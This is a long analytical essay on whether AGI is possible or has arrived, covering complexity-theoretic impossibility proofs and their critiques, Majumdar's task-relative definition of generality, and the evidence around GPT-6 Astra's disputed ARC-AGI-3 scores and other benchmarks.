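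To show that a problem is intractable, researchers usually prove that it is NP-hard. This means that a fast method for solving it would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, including many scheduling and routing problems. Nearly all computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it. The theorem assumes a version of this belief that also covers methods that use random numbers. This assumption is very safe, and the dispute over the theorem is not about it.

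### The AI-by-Learning problem

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data and can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. They call her task AI-by-Learning. She starts with two things:

- A way to draw examples from a distribution D. Each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. Both are strings of 0s and 1s, and a situation has at most n digits.
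- A number K, the length of the longest program she can store.

She has to find a program A, no longer than K, that meets this condition:

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation drawn from D, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours that a person might show in that situation. The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the chance of picking a human-like behaviour at random, and ε(n) is the margin by which the program must beat that chance. Dr. Ingenia needs to succeed only with probability δ(n). Both ε and δ can be tiny, as long as they are at least 1/nᵈ for some fixed d once n is large enough.

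Suppose n is 100, there are 1,000 possible behaviours and 10 of them are human-like in each situation. Random choice is right 1% of the time. If ε is 1/n², the program has to be right 1.01% of the time. If δ is also 1/n², Dr. Ingenia's method may fail in 9,999 attempts out of 10,000. The proof sets the standard this low so that building a real human-like AI would be at least as hard as her task.

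### How the proof works

The proof is a reduction, which shows that a fast method for one problem would provide a fast method for another that is known to be hard. The hard problem is called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver gets a number k and can draw examples (x, y), where x is a string of n binary digits and y is a single 0 or 1. The solver also has a promise that one of two statements is true:

- Some efficient program of length k or less always predicts y correctly from x.
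- No program of length k or less is right more often than 1/2 + 1/2^(n^c), where c is a constant between 0 and 1.

With c = 1/2, the extra amount in the second statement is about one in a million when n is 400, and one in 10³⁰ when n is 10,000. The solver has to determine which statement is true. Shuichi Hirahara's 2022 work implies that this is intractable, even though the two cases are so far apart.

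The reduction has four steps:

1. Suppose that a fast learning method for AI-by-Learning exists.
2. Take any Perfect-vs-Chance problem, call each x a "situation" and each y a "behaviour", and set K equal to k. There are two possible behaviours and one is right, so chance is 50%.
3. Run the learning method many times and test each program it produces on fresh examples.
4. Keep the best program. If it clearly beats 50%, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

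If a perfect program exists, the learning method will almost certainly produce a program that does better than chance within enough runs, but if none exists, it can't produce one that does detectably better. The four steps would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. Hirahara's result rules this out, so there is no fast learning method for AI-by-Learning.

The second step uses *any* Perfect-vs-Chance problem, and these problems need not involve people. The theorem establishes that every fast learning method fails on at least one distribution from which a computer can efficiently draw examples.

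### Whether the theorem is about people

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that van Rooij and colleagues use D for two different things. D is the distribution of human behaviour when they explain the problem, but in their proof it can be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. The theorem would therefore still be true if a learning method did well on human behaviour but failed on some of the other distributions, which could happen.

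Guerzhoy shows this by applying the proof to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. If we replace "human behaviour" with "the labels of ImageNet pictures", every line of the mathematics stays the same, and we seem to have proved that no one can feasibly train a computer to label the pictures. Neural networks have labelled such pictures well since 2012. A similar substitution would "prove" that a computer can't feasibly learn to tell whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the midpoint of the scale, a task that takes a few lines of code. This seems decisive against the paper's inference, because an argument that works equally well for a trivial task can't show that a particular task is hard.

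Human behaviour is also highly structured. For example, people's chess moves follow the rules of chess, so a learner can ignore every distribution that includes illegal moves. The distributions known to be infeasible to learn are very different. One kind uses a cryptographic hash function, whose input nobody can feasibly work out from its output. To prove that human behaviour is as hard to learn, someone would need a precise mathematical description of it, and nobody has one.

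The proof might be repaired by showing that human behaviour includes some of the hard cases, such as computing hash functions. Van Rooij and colleagues note that people with pen and paper can in principle compute anything a computer can, so they could compute these functions by hand. Guerzhoy doubts that people can really execute arbitrary algorithms, and adds that the difficulty depends on what the learner sees. If the data include the person's written working, or computer code for the same function, the problem may become easy. If the data leave out something essential, such as the secret key to a code, another person couldn't predict the result either, so a system that couldn't break the code would be no less human-like.

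Van Rooij and her co-authors do not appear to have published a direct answer to Guerzhoy, though van Rooij and Guest still cited the 2024 paper in support of the same conclusion in 2026. The closest thing to an answer is the 2024 paper's argument that Dr. Ingenia's conditions are so favourable that real engineers must have a harder task. Her data are cleaner than theirs, but she must handle whatever distribution she is given, while they must handle only the one that people produce. The result is therefore not a lower bound on the difficulty of their task.

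Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable. That question is as open as it was before the theorem.

### Worst cases and typical cases

Results about NP-hard problems describe the worst case, so an NP-hard problem can still have many easy cases. The standard example is satisfiability, the problem of finding true-or-false values that meet a list of conditions such as "a is true or b is false". The general problem is NP-hard, but if each condition mentions at most two variables, a computer can solve it quickly even for long lists. Engineers who check computer chip designs routinely solve much messier versions with huge numbers of variables, because the designs have structure that their software can exploit.

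*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026) sorts arguments against language models by the kind of limit they claim, such as uncomputability or intractability. It finds that even the arguments that can be stated formally are far from proved, often because they rely on worst-case results, which don't settle the average case.

An average-case result wouldn't be enough either. It would average over some collection of distributions, and human behaviour is not a random member of any such collection. As with the no free lunch theorem, nearly every distribution in the collection could be impossible to learn while the distribution of human behaviour was easy to learn.

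The theorem also concerns what happens as n grows without limit, and it gives no value of n at which the required computation becomes prohibitive. The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* argues on similar grounds that complexity theory has no practical implications for what AI or people can do. The post describes the theory as mainly about deterministic methods, but this theorem covers randomised ones too. Its conclusion also goes a little too far, because online banking relies on certain mathematical problems being hard in practice. But banks choose problems and key sizes that the best known methods can't handle, and Van Rooij and colleagues have not shown that human behaviour is a problem of that kind.

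### Children and existing AI systems

Children learn to talk and to behave roughly as other people do in a few years and from a limited number of examples. On the paper's assumption that what goes on in their heads is a computation, at least one feasible process learns a good deal of human behaviour. This would be hard to explain if the theorem did show that no feasible process could learn human-like behaviour from examples.

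Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that children start with a brain shaped by billions of years of evolution, and that finding such a starting point is the intractable part. That might be true, but the theorem doesn't prove it. The theorem places no limit on what a learning method may have built in, and children count as a method with a great deal built in. Developers also don't have to repeat evolution blindly, because they can choose a network design that suits the data, as they did for images, and use centuries of written knowledge.

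The paper's conclusion is also hard to reconcile with what AI systems can already do. The authors apply it to separate abilities, including language, reasoning and perception, and say that existing systems fail to meet even Dr. Ingenia's low standard. But that standard only requires beating random choice. There are about 4 × 10²⁸ strings of 20 characters made from the alphabet and the space. Even if a billion billion of them were acceptable replies to a remark, someone typing at random would produce one about once in 40 billion attempts. A language model produces an acceptable reply most of the time. Strictly speaking, no test can show that a system meets the standard, because the standard concerns ever-larger values of n, but for the same reason, the mistakes researchers find in current systems can't confirm that they fail it.

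The authors also say that AI will be "wrong in exponentially many situations", but this is less damaging than it sounds. If each situation is described by 100 binary digits, there are about 10³⁰ possible situations, so a system that was right 99.9999% of the time could still be wrong in 10²⁴ of them.

Even a sound version of the proof would rule out only one route to one kind of AGI. Dr. Ingenia has only examples of what people do, whereas a model that learns to write programs by reinforcement learning also gets feedback on whether its programs work. Most definitions of AGI, such as OpenAI's, also require only that the system do the work, not that it behave like a person while doing it.

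The paper's advice to cognitive scientists has better support because it doesn't depend on the theorem. Two programs can sort the same list correctly by different methods, and someone who sees only the sorted list can't tell which method was used. Similarly, a language model may give humanlike answers without working the way people do. The authors call such systems "decoys" when researchers treat them as explanations of the mind. They are also right that showing something is possible in principle doesn't show that it is feasible, let alone inevitable.

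### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

The entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith make a broader claim in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). They hold that AGI is impossible, however much time and computing power its builders have. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The only way to engineer an AGI is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
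2. To emulate a system, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
3. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
4. The brain and nervous system are a complex system.

Landgrebe and Smith call a system complex when its parts interact in ways that change over time, its behaviour depends on its surroundings, and small differences can have large effects. A long record of such a system's past may not represent its future. A record of a million throws of a die describes the next million very well, but people invent words, change their aims and react to one another, so a record of past conversations is a poorer guide to the next ones. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that machine learning can't overcome this problem by training on more data. Dreyfus had also argued that formal rules can't capture human skill, but he did not present his case as a mathematical one.

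The third premise is plausible if "predicts" means forecasting exactly what a system will do. But an AGI would need to reply sensibly to what a particular person says, not forecast what she will say next Tuesday. Similarly, weather simulations produce realistic storms even though they can't predict whether it will rain in Paris on a given day next year.

The argument therefore depends mostly on its first premise, that only an emulation of the brain could match human intelligence. Chess programs and AlphaFold outperform people at specific tasks without imitating them. Landgrebe and Smith accept that narrow AI can do this but deny that a general system could. They may be right, but the mathematics of complex systems doesn't establish it, because it concerns how hard the brain is to model, not whether other designs could be as capable.

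Human learning also poses a problem for the argument, because children learn to deal with other people, who are complex systems, without any mathematical model of them. Landgrebe and Smith can answer that a child is a complex system herself, whereas a computer can only run mathematical models. But then they need a separate reason to think that running a model can't produce the same competence, which is the point in dispute.

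In 2019 Landgrebe and Smith argued that it was mathematically impossible to program a machine to master human dialogue "in its full generality". Judges have since mistaken GPT-4.5 for the human in most of a series of five-minute typed conversations. This shows that machine learning can take dialogue much further than the highly restricted settings in which Landgrebe and Smith expected machines to succeed. It doesn't refute their claim, because five minutes of typing is far from full generality.

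### Generality relative to a set of tasks

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, asks whether AGI is a well-defined property at all. The answer is that it becomes one only after someone has specified four things: a family of tasks, how often each task comes up, how to score performance, and a budget of resources such as time, memory and computation. A system's generality is then its average score:

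G = average of Π(τ, A; B) over tasks τ drawn from μ

A is the system, B is its budget, Π is its score on a task, and μ is the distribution of tasks. Suppose a system scores 90% on office tasks and 20% on physical ones. Its average is 76% if 80% of the tasks are office tasks, and 34% if 80% are physical. Neither average is the system's real generality. Legg and Hutter's measure has the same problem, because its weights depend on the choice of reference machine.

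Majumdar, like LeCun, holds that people aren't general in any absolute sense either. This makes the argument fairer than one that sets a standard only for machines, but it also means the argument doesn't rule out AGI as most people use the term. It rules out claims that a system is general without qualification, which Majumdar calls undefined rather than false.

The paper also claims that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution of tasks can make a system stop counting as an AGI. How much this matters depends on what counts as small. Suppose a system must average at least 95% to count as an AGI, and it scores 96%. If 2% of the tasks change to ones that it always fails, its average may fall to 94%. It would then no longer count as an AGI, but it would be almost as useful as before. When scores range from 0 to 1, moving a given share of the probability to other tasks cannot change the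 average by more than that share.

A change can also be small because every task changes only slightly. Majumdar covers this case with a second measure, Wasserstein distance, which depends on both how much probability moves between tasks and how far it moves. By this measure, a tiny change could ruin a system's score if the system failed on slightly reworded versions of every question. The irrelevant clauses that misled language models on school mathematics problems are a mild example. Testers have to find out by experiment whether a given system has this weakness.

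### Why no program can certify every AGI

Majumdar's last result is that no computable procedure can certify AGI by approving every system that qualifies and rejecting every one that doesn't. The argument draws on Rice's theorem, from 1953. According to the theorem, if a property concerns what programs do, and some programs have it while others lack it, no program can correctly determine for every program whether it has that property.

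The standard proof, adapted to AGI, starts by supposing that a perfect certifier exists. Given a system G that qualifies as AGI and any program P, we can build a new system that first runs P and then, if P finishes, behaves exactly like G. If P runs forever, the new system never starts behaving like G. The new system is an AGI exactly when P finishes, so the certifier could determine whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that, so the perfect certifier can't exist.

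This argument depends on programs that may run forever. But Majumdar's definition gives each system a budget, and a system that used its whole budget on P would fail. If there were also only finitely many tasks, a tester with enough computing power could in principle run the system on all of them and calculate its score. Undecidability is therefore a problem only if the number of tasks or the running time is unlimited. Majumdar also limits the certifier's resources, which makes certification harder, but that obstacle is different from undecidability.

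Rice's theorem also allows proofs about particular programs. No program can decide for every program whether it sorts lists correctly, but programmers have proved that many sorting programs are correct. A proof about a large neural network would be much harder, partly because nobody can write down exactly what "general" behaviour is.

Majumdar also concludes that a plan for AI to improve itself would be ill-posed if the system had to prove at each step that its new version was still an AGI, because the system can't certify this perfectly any more than an outside program can. But a developer, or the system itself, could rely on strong evidence instead. A system that fails at least 1% of its tasks has less than a 5% chance of passing all of 300 tasks chosen at random, so passing them all is good evidence that its failure rate is below 1%.

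People certify one another in much the same way. A driving examiner watches a learner for less than an hour, which doesn't prove that the learner can handle every road. Such evidence is only as good as the match between the test and the situations that follow, and that match is harder to judge for an AI system that millions of people will use for tasks its testers never considered.

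## GPT-6 Astra and the claims that AGI has arrived

In September 2026, two leading figures in the AI industry said that AGI had arrived. Both were talking about GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3. Their claims publicly raised the question of what would count as good enough evidence.

### What Brockman and Huang said

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters at the launch briefing that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* also quotes him as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that he thought people might look back and date AGI to about this time, perhaps to this model.

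OpenAI's launch materials were more cautious and made no formal claim of AGI, as Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes. Despite its title, Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) describes AGI's arrival as Brockman's own belief. Sam Altman had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

Brockman's definition of AGI is unclear. TNW's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) cites OpenAI's description of AGI as systems generally smarter than humans, but does not quote Brockman defining the term. He told reporters that readers could decide for themselves whether Astra qualified. According to Fortune (2026), he linked the start of the AGI era to computer use, Astra's ability to operate ordinary software. He also said that AGI had come in bits and pieces,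 not in the single moment he had once predicted.

Brockman came closest to a definition in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the announcement. He called AGI "this blurry thing" and said the real question was whether a system could learn from its user and adapt to their needs. He considered it a detail whether the system did this by changing its weights or by writing notes. This definition is based on learning, so skill at filling in forms and spreadsheets is only indirect evidence that a system meets it. He also predicted that Astra, the model before it or the one after it would "cross most people's AGI threshold", which is a forecast about what people will call AGI.

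Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, was blunter, writing on X on September 6 that "AGI has arrived" without giving a definition. TNW's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that he was replying to the head of Crusoe, which built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas. The head of Crusoe had called the town "the birthplace of AGI". Huang added that another 400,000 processors were on the way. Nvidia sells those processors and had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. These interests are a reason to look for better evidence than Huang's opinion, though they don't make him wrong.

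### Earlier claims in 2026

Huang had made a similar claim in March, in response to a definition from the podcaster Lex Fridman. Fridman described AGI as AI that could "essentially do your job", meaning that it could launch a company and make it worth more than a billion dollars, according to TechRadar's *‘I think we’ve achieved AGI’*. Huang said he thought this had been achieved. Barrientos reports in *The Billion-Dollar Asterisk* that Huang's examples included viral apps and temporary successes, and that he admitted 100,000 AI agents could not build Nvidia. One good idea and some luck might briefly make an app worth a billion dollars, so an AI could meet Fridman's definition without being able to do most of Huang's job.

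In February, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, had made a more careful argument in *Nature* that AI already had human-level intelligence. They started from a common informal definition, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can. They added that such a system need not work the way people do, and that it need not be perfect or know everything, since no person is perfect or knows everything either.

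Chen and colleagues grouped their evidence into levels of increasing difficulty. Language models could hold a conversation and pass school exams, and judges had taken GPT-4.5 for the human in most of their conversations. At a higher level, models had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, written complex programs and helped with research. Chen and colleagues thought that we credit other people with general intelligence on this kind of evidence, and that it would be inconsistent to demand more from a machine.

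The philosopher Edward Feser replied that they had no serious definition of intelligence and so no serious way to detect it. *Why The Recent Claims Of AGI Fail* quotes his main objection, that their evidence amounts to "a stale appeal to the Turing test". In his view, this test shows what would lead us to judge a machine intelligent, not what would make it intelligent, so it can't tell real intelligence from a clever simulation.

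Feser is right that behaviour can't settle the matter for anyone who thinks intelligence is more than behaviour. But it is unfair to reduce all the evidence to the Turing test, because the correctness of an Olympiad proof, unlike success in the imitation game, doesn't depend on a judge who can be fooled. The argument by Chen and colleagues has a different weakness, since a list of successes doesn't show what is missing. A model could do everything on their list and still, like GPT-5 in the ten-ability test, be unable to remember the next day what a user had taught it.

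### Two scores for the same model

The strongest independent evidence about Astra came from ARC Prize, which tested it on ARC-AGI-3, the set of games without instructions. The score depended heavily on the harness, the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory and inputs.

In the standard harness, Astra loses its private reasoning after each request. It can carry notes forward, but it has to choose what to write in them. One note, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", recorded the player's position, that it was carrying nothing, and the direction it faced. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses features that OpenAI designed for its models. These features preserve the model's reasoning between requests, in a form ARC Prize can't read, and condense long conversations.

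| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, standard harness | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
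| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The two headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best in their columns and come from different effort settings. At maximum effort, the adapter added 36 points. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points to the bottom row, where Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and no reasoning effort, far above its best result in the standard harness. The adapter runs cost less at every setting. On the games Astra solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter, presumably because it didn't have to work out the same things again.

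Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with a score of 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large improvement.

With the adapter, Astra also needed fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels, and on average it needed about half as many. Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, described this in OpenAI's launch post as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark".

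### Does context management belong to the system?

Someone who accepts the higher score can argue that remembering one's own reasoning is a normal part of thinking. The people who played the games remembered their plans between moves. Astra still has to discover the rules and the goal, because the adapter gives it no information about either. TNW notes that the adapter relies on documented features that any developer can use. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* calls the adapter inaccessible to rival developers, which matters when comparing Astra with other companies' models but doesn't change what Astra's users can do.

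ARC Prize keeps the standard harness because it gives every model the same minimal interface. It also believes that a future AGI should be able to win the games under these conditions, deciding for itself what to write down. Choosing what will matter later is part of contextual reasoning, and Astra's lower score suggests that it is much worse at this than at reasoning when no information is lost. However, a person might also do worse if they had to play from written notes alone, which ARC Prize's human players did not have to do.

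The harness has to be limited, or the score would reveal little about the model. ARC Prize also tried Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run programs. In a maze game with guards and patrols, Astra wrote separate programs to find a route, handle combat and predict the patrols. The human players had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats the result as the joint performance of a model and its tools. According to TNW, Nvidia built a harness with which Claude Opus 5 cleared every level, although it had scored 30.2% in the standard harness.

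One reasonable distinction is between features that a company supplies for every kind of task and software made for these games. On that basis, 99.9% is the right figure for what Astra can do as a product, while 62.7% is appropriate for comparing it with other models under equal conditions. Neither figure measures lasting memory, because both harnesses preserve information only within a game.

ARC Prize did not accept even the higher score as proof of AGI. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a near-perfect score would not be enough, and it repeated the point after testing Astra, writing "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of life lacks.

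The foundation is now considering tests of open-ended innovation and of AI that improves itself. Such tests would depart from Chollet's working criterion that tasks should be easy for regular people and hard for AI. Regular people can't do AI research, so failing at it would not show that a system lacks an ability everyone has.

### The AGI Society's comparison

On September 10 the AGI Society measured Astra against tests of general intelligence that researchers had proposed since Turing. Most of the recent benchmarks have no pass mark for AGI, so the comparison can give only Astra's score on them. Except for ARC-AGI-3, most of the scores below come from OpenAI itself.

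| Test | What the system has to do | Astra's result |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Learn and win games without instructions | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve expert-level mathematics problems | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operate a computer | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Complete realistic office tasks | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Do software and system administration work by typing commands | 57.9% |
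| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Answer very difficult academic questions | 57.2% |
| AutomationBench | Complete business workflows across several applications | 41.4% |
| Imitation game | Pass for a person in conversation | Evidence from earlier GPT models only |
| Lovelace test | Create something its designers can't account for | Evidence from earlier GPT models only |

Astra came close to a perfect score on two of these tests, but it failed more than half of the workflows in AutomationBench. The AGI Society adds that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the other abilities researchers have proposed. The published results concern work on a computer, so they can't show whether a robot controlled by Astra could make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. They also don't amount to Nilsson's employment test, which would require Astra to do whole jobs acceptably.

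Within days of the launch, OpenAI also announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations that describe moving fluids always have well-behaved solutions. The proof would be a major achievement if correct, but OpenAI said that a more capable internal model had produced it. Astra translated the proof into a form that a computer can check, and verified it. The AGI Society noted that the proof still needed independent scrutiny, and that abilities spread across several systems do not all belong to one of them.

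OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra but withdrew it over safety concerns, according to Live Science. It is a different model from GPT-6 Astra, which was released in September, so its results can't support a claim about GPT-6 Astra.

### The Marcus–Brundage tasks

The comparison also includes a test that comes from a bet. At the end of 2024 Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, listed ten tasks and bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of them by the end of 2027:

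1. Follow a new film and discuss its plot and characters without inventing anything.
2. Do the same with a new novel.
3. Write short biographies and obituaries without false claims.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs that cite only real cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
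7. Write books good enough to win a Pulitzer Prize.
8. Write screenplays good enough to win an Oscar.
9. Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize.
10. Translate mathematical proofs from the published literature into a form that a computer can check.

The seventh, eighth and ninth tasks allow little or no human help. When Astra came out, Marcus wrote that no AI had succeeded at any of the ten, as far as he knew, and hoped that someone would try Astra on them. The forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI* reproduces his comments. The ARC-AGI-3 games that Astra was tested on resemble the fourth task, though most commercial video games are much more complicated. Astra's work on the Navier–Stokes proof resembles the tenth, but that task covers the whole mathematical literature rather than one proof. The bet also requires reliable success.

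In *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. Marcus had helped write the ten-ability definition, which requires the abilities of a well-educated adult, but he answered Huang with a list of ten tasks, several of which look more like superintelligence. The point about difficulty is fair. Three of the tasks call for prize-winning work, and a system that did the other seven would still need to do one of these three to qualify, which very few people could do.

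The charge of moving the goalposts is weaker, because Marcus made the bet almost a year before the ten-ability definition appeared and long before Astra. He and Brundage also treated success at eight tasks as strong evidence of generality. Passing such a test can support a claim of AGI, but failing it doesn't refute one, just as not winning a Nobel Prize doesn't show that a scientist is incompetent.

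### What other evaluators found

Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of AI models, found no overall improvement in Astra over GPT-5.6 Sol. Both scored 61 on the company's Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored five points higher. The company then revised the index to include harder tasks and more private questions, which it says are meant to prevent gaming.

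The separate results are more informative. Artificial Analysis found that Astra's hallucination rate on a knowledge test was 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor. This rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it should have admitted that it didn't know. Astra also did better at long knowledge-work tasks, but worse at customer support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents.

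It also did worse on GDPval-AA, a version of the test of valuable work in 44 occupations. TNW puts the drop at about 80 Elo points, a gap that means evaluators would prefer the older model's work in about 61% of comparisons.

Business Standard reasonably argues that Astra has moved closer to the "highly autonomous" part of the Charter's definition. On OSWorld, for example, Astra did better than its predecessor and took about 40 minutes per task instead of 75. But the definition also requires a system to outperform people at most economically valuable work, and Astra's 41.4% score on business workflows and its decline on GDPval-AA don't show that it does.

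OpenAI also changed some of its published figures after the launch. The hallucination rate from its own tests went from 4.2% to 2% and back. The draft it had sent to journalists gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, but the published post gave a higher score. Both numbers are in ARC Prize's table, so OpenAI probably switched from the maximum-effort result to the best one. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford use the term "benchmaxxing" for rerunning tests under different conditions until the score improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI gave a more innocent explanation, that scores often change in the last hours before a launch. He suggested that companies state what changed whenever they revise a score.

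METR's November results were similarly mixed, with models doing better at long software tasks than at work that requires judgement.

### The critics' objections

Within hours, Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat", according to Forrester. Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) reports two further objections from Marcus. He thought Astra fell short of conventional definitions of AGI because its advances in areas such as programming did not show general capability. He also doubted that high benchmark scores could show general capability.

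Rebecca Johnson, a specialist in AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that she did not believe Astra had achieved AGI, because no definition or measure was stable enough to judge it by. If she is right about the definitions, nobody can show that Astra isn't AGI either. She also asked more specific questions that are harder to dismiss, including which humans an AGI must be smarter than, at what, and with what tools and memory. The two ARC-AGI-3 scores show how much tools and memory can matter.

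Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, had been using Astra. He told Musser that it only did things he could do on his own, but faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. However, a system that did everything an expert does, only faster, would meet many definitions of AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had said in a 2023 essay that AGI already existed, so by their standard Astra was not the first.

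Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, accepted that ARC-AGI-3 measures an important ability, adapting efficiently to new problems, but said that it leaves out many other parts of intelligence. He doubted that there would ever be a single test for AGI. He predicted that people would find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do that Astra fails at", and promised to eat his hat if they didn't. He gave no example in the article. The car-wash question would have been an example for several chatbots at the start of the year, but testing his prediction would require giving the same simple tasks to Astra and to a group of eight-year-olds.
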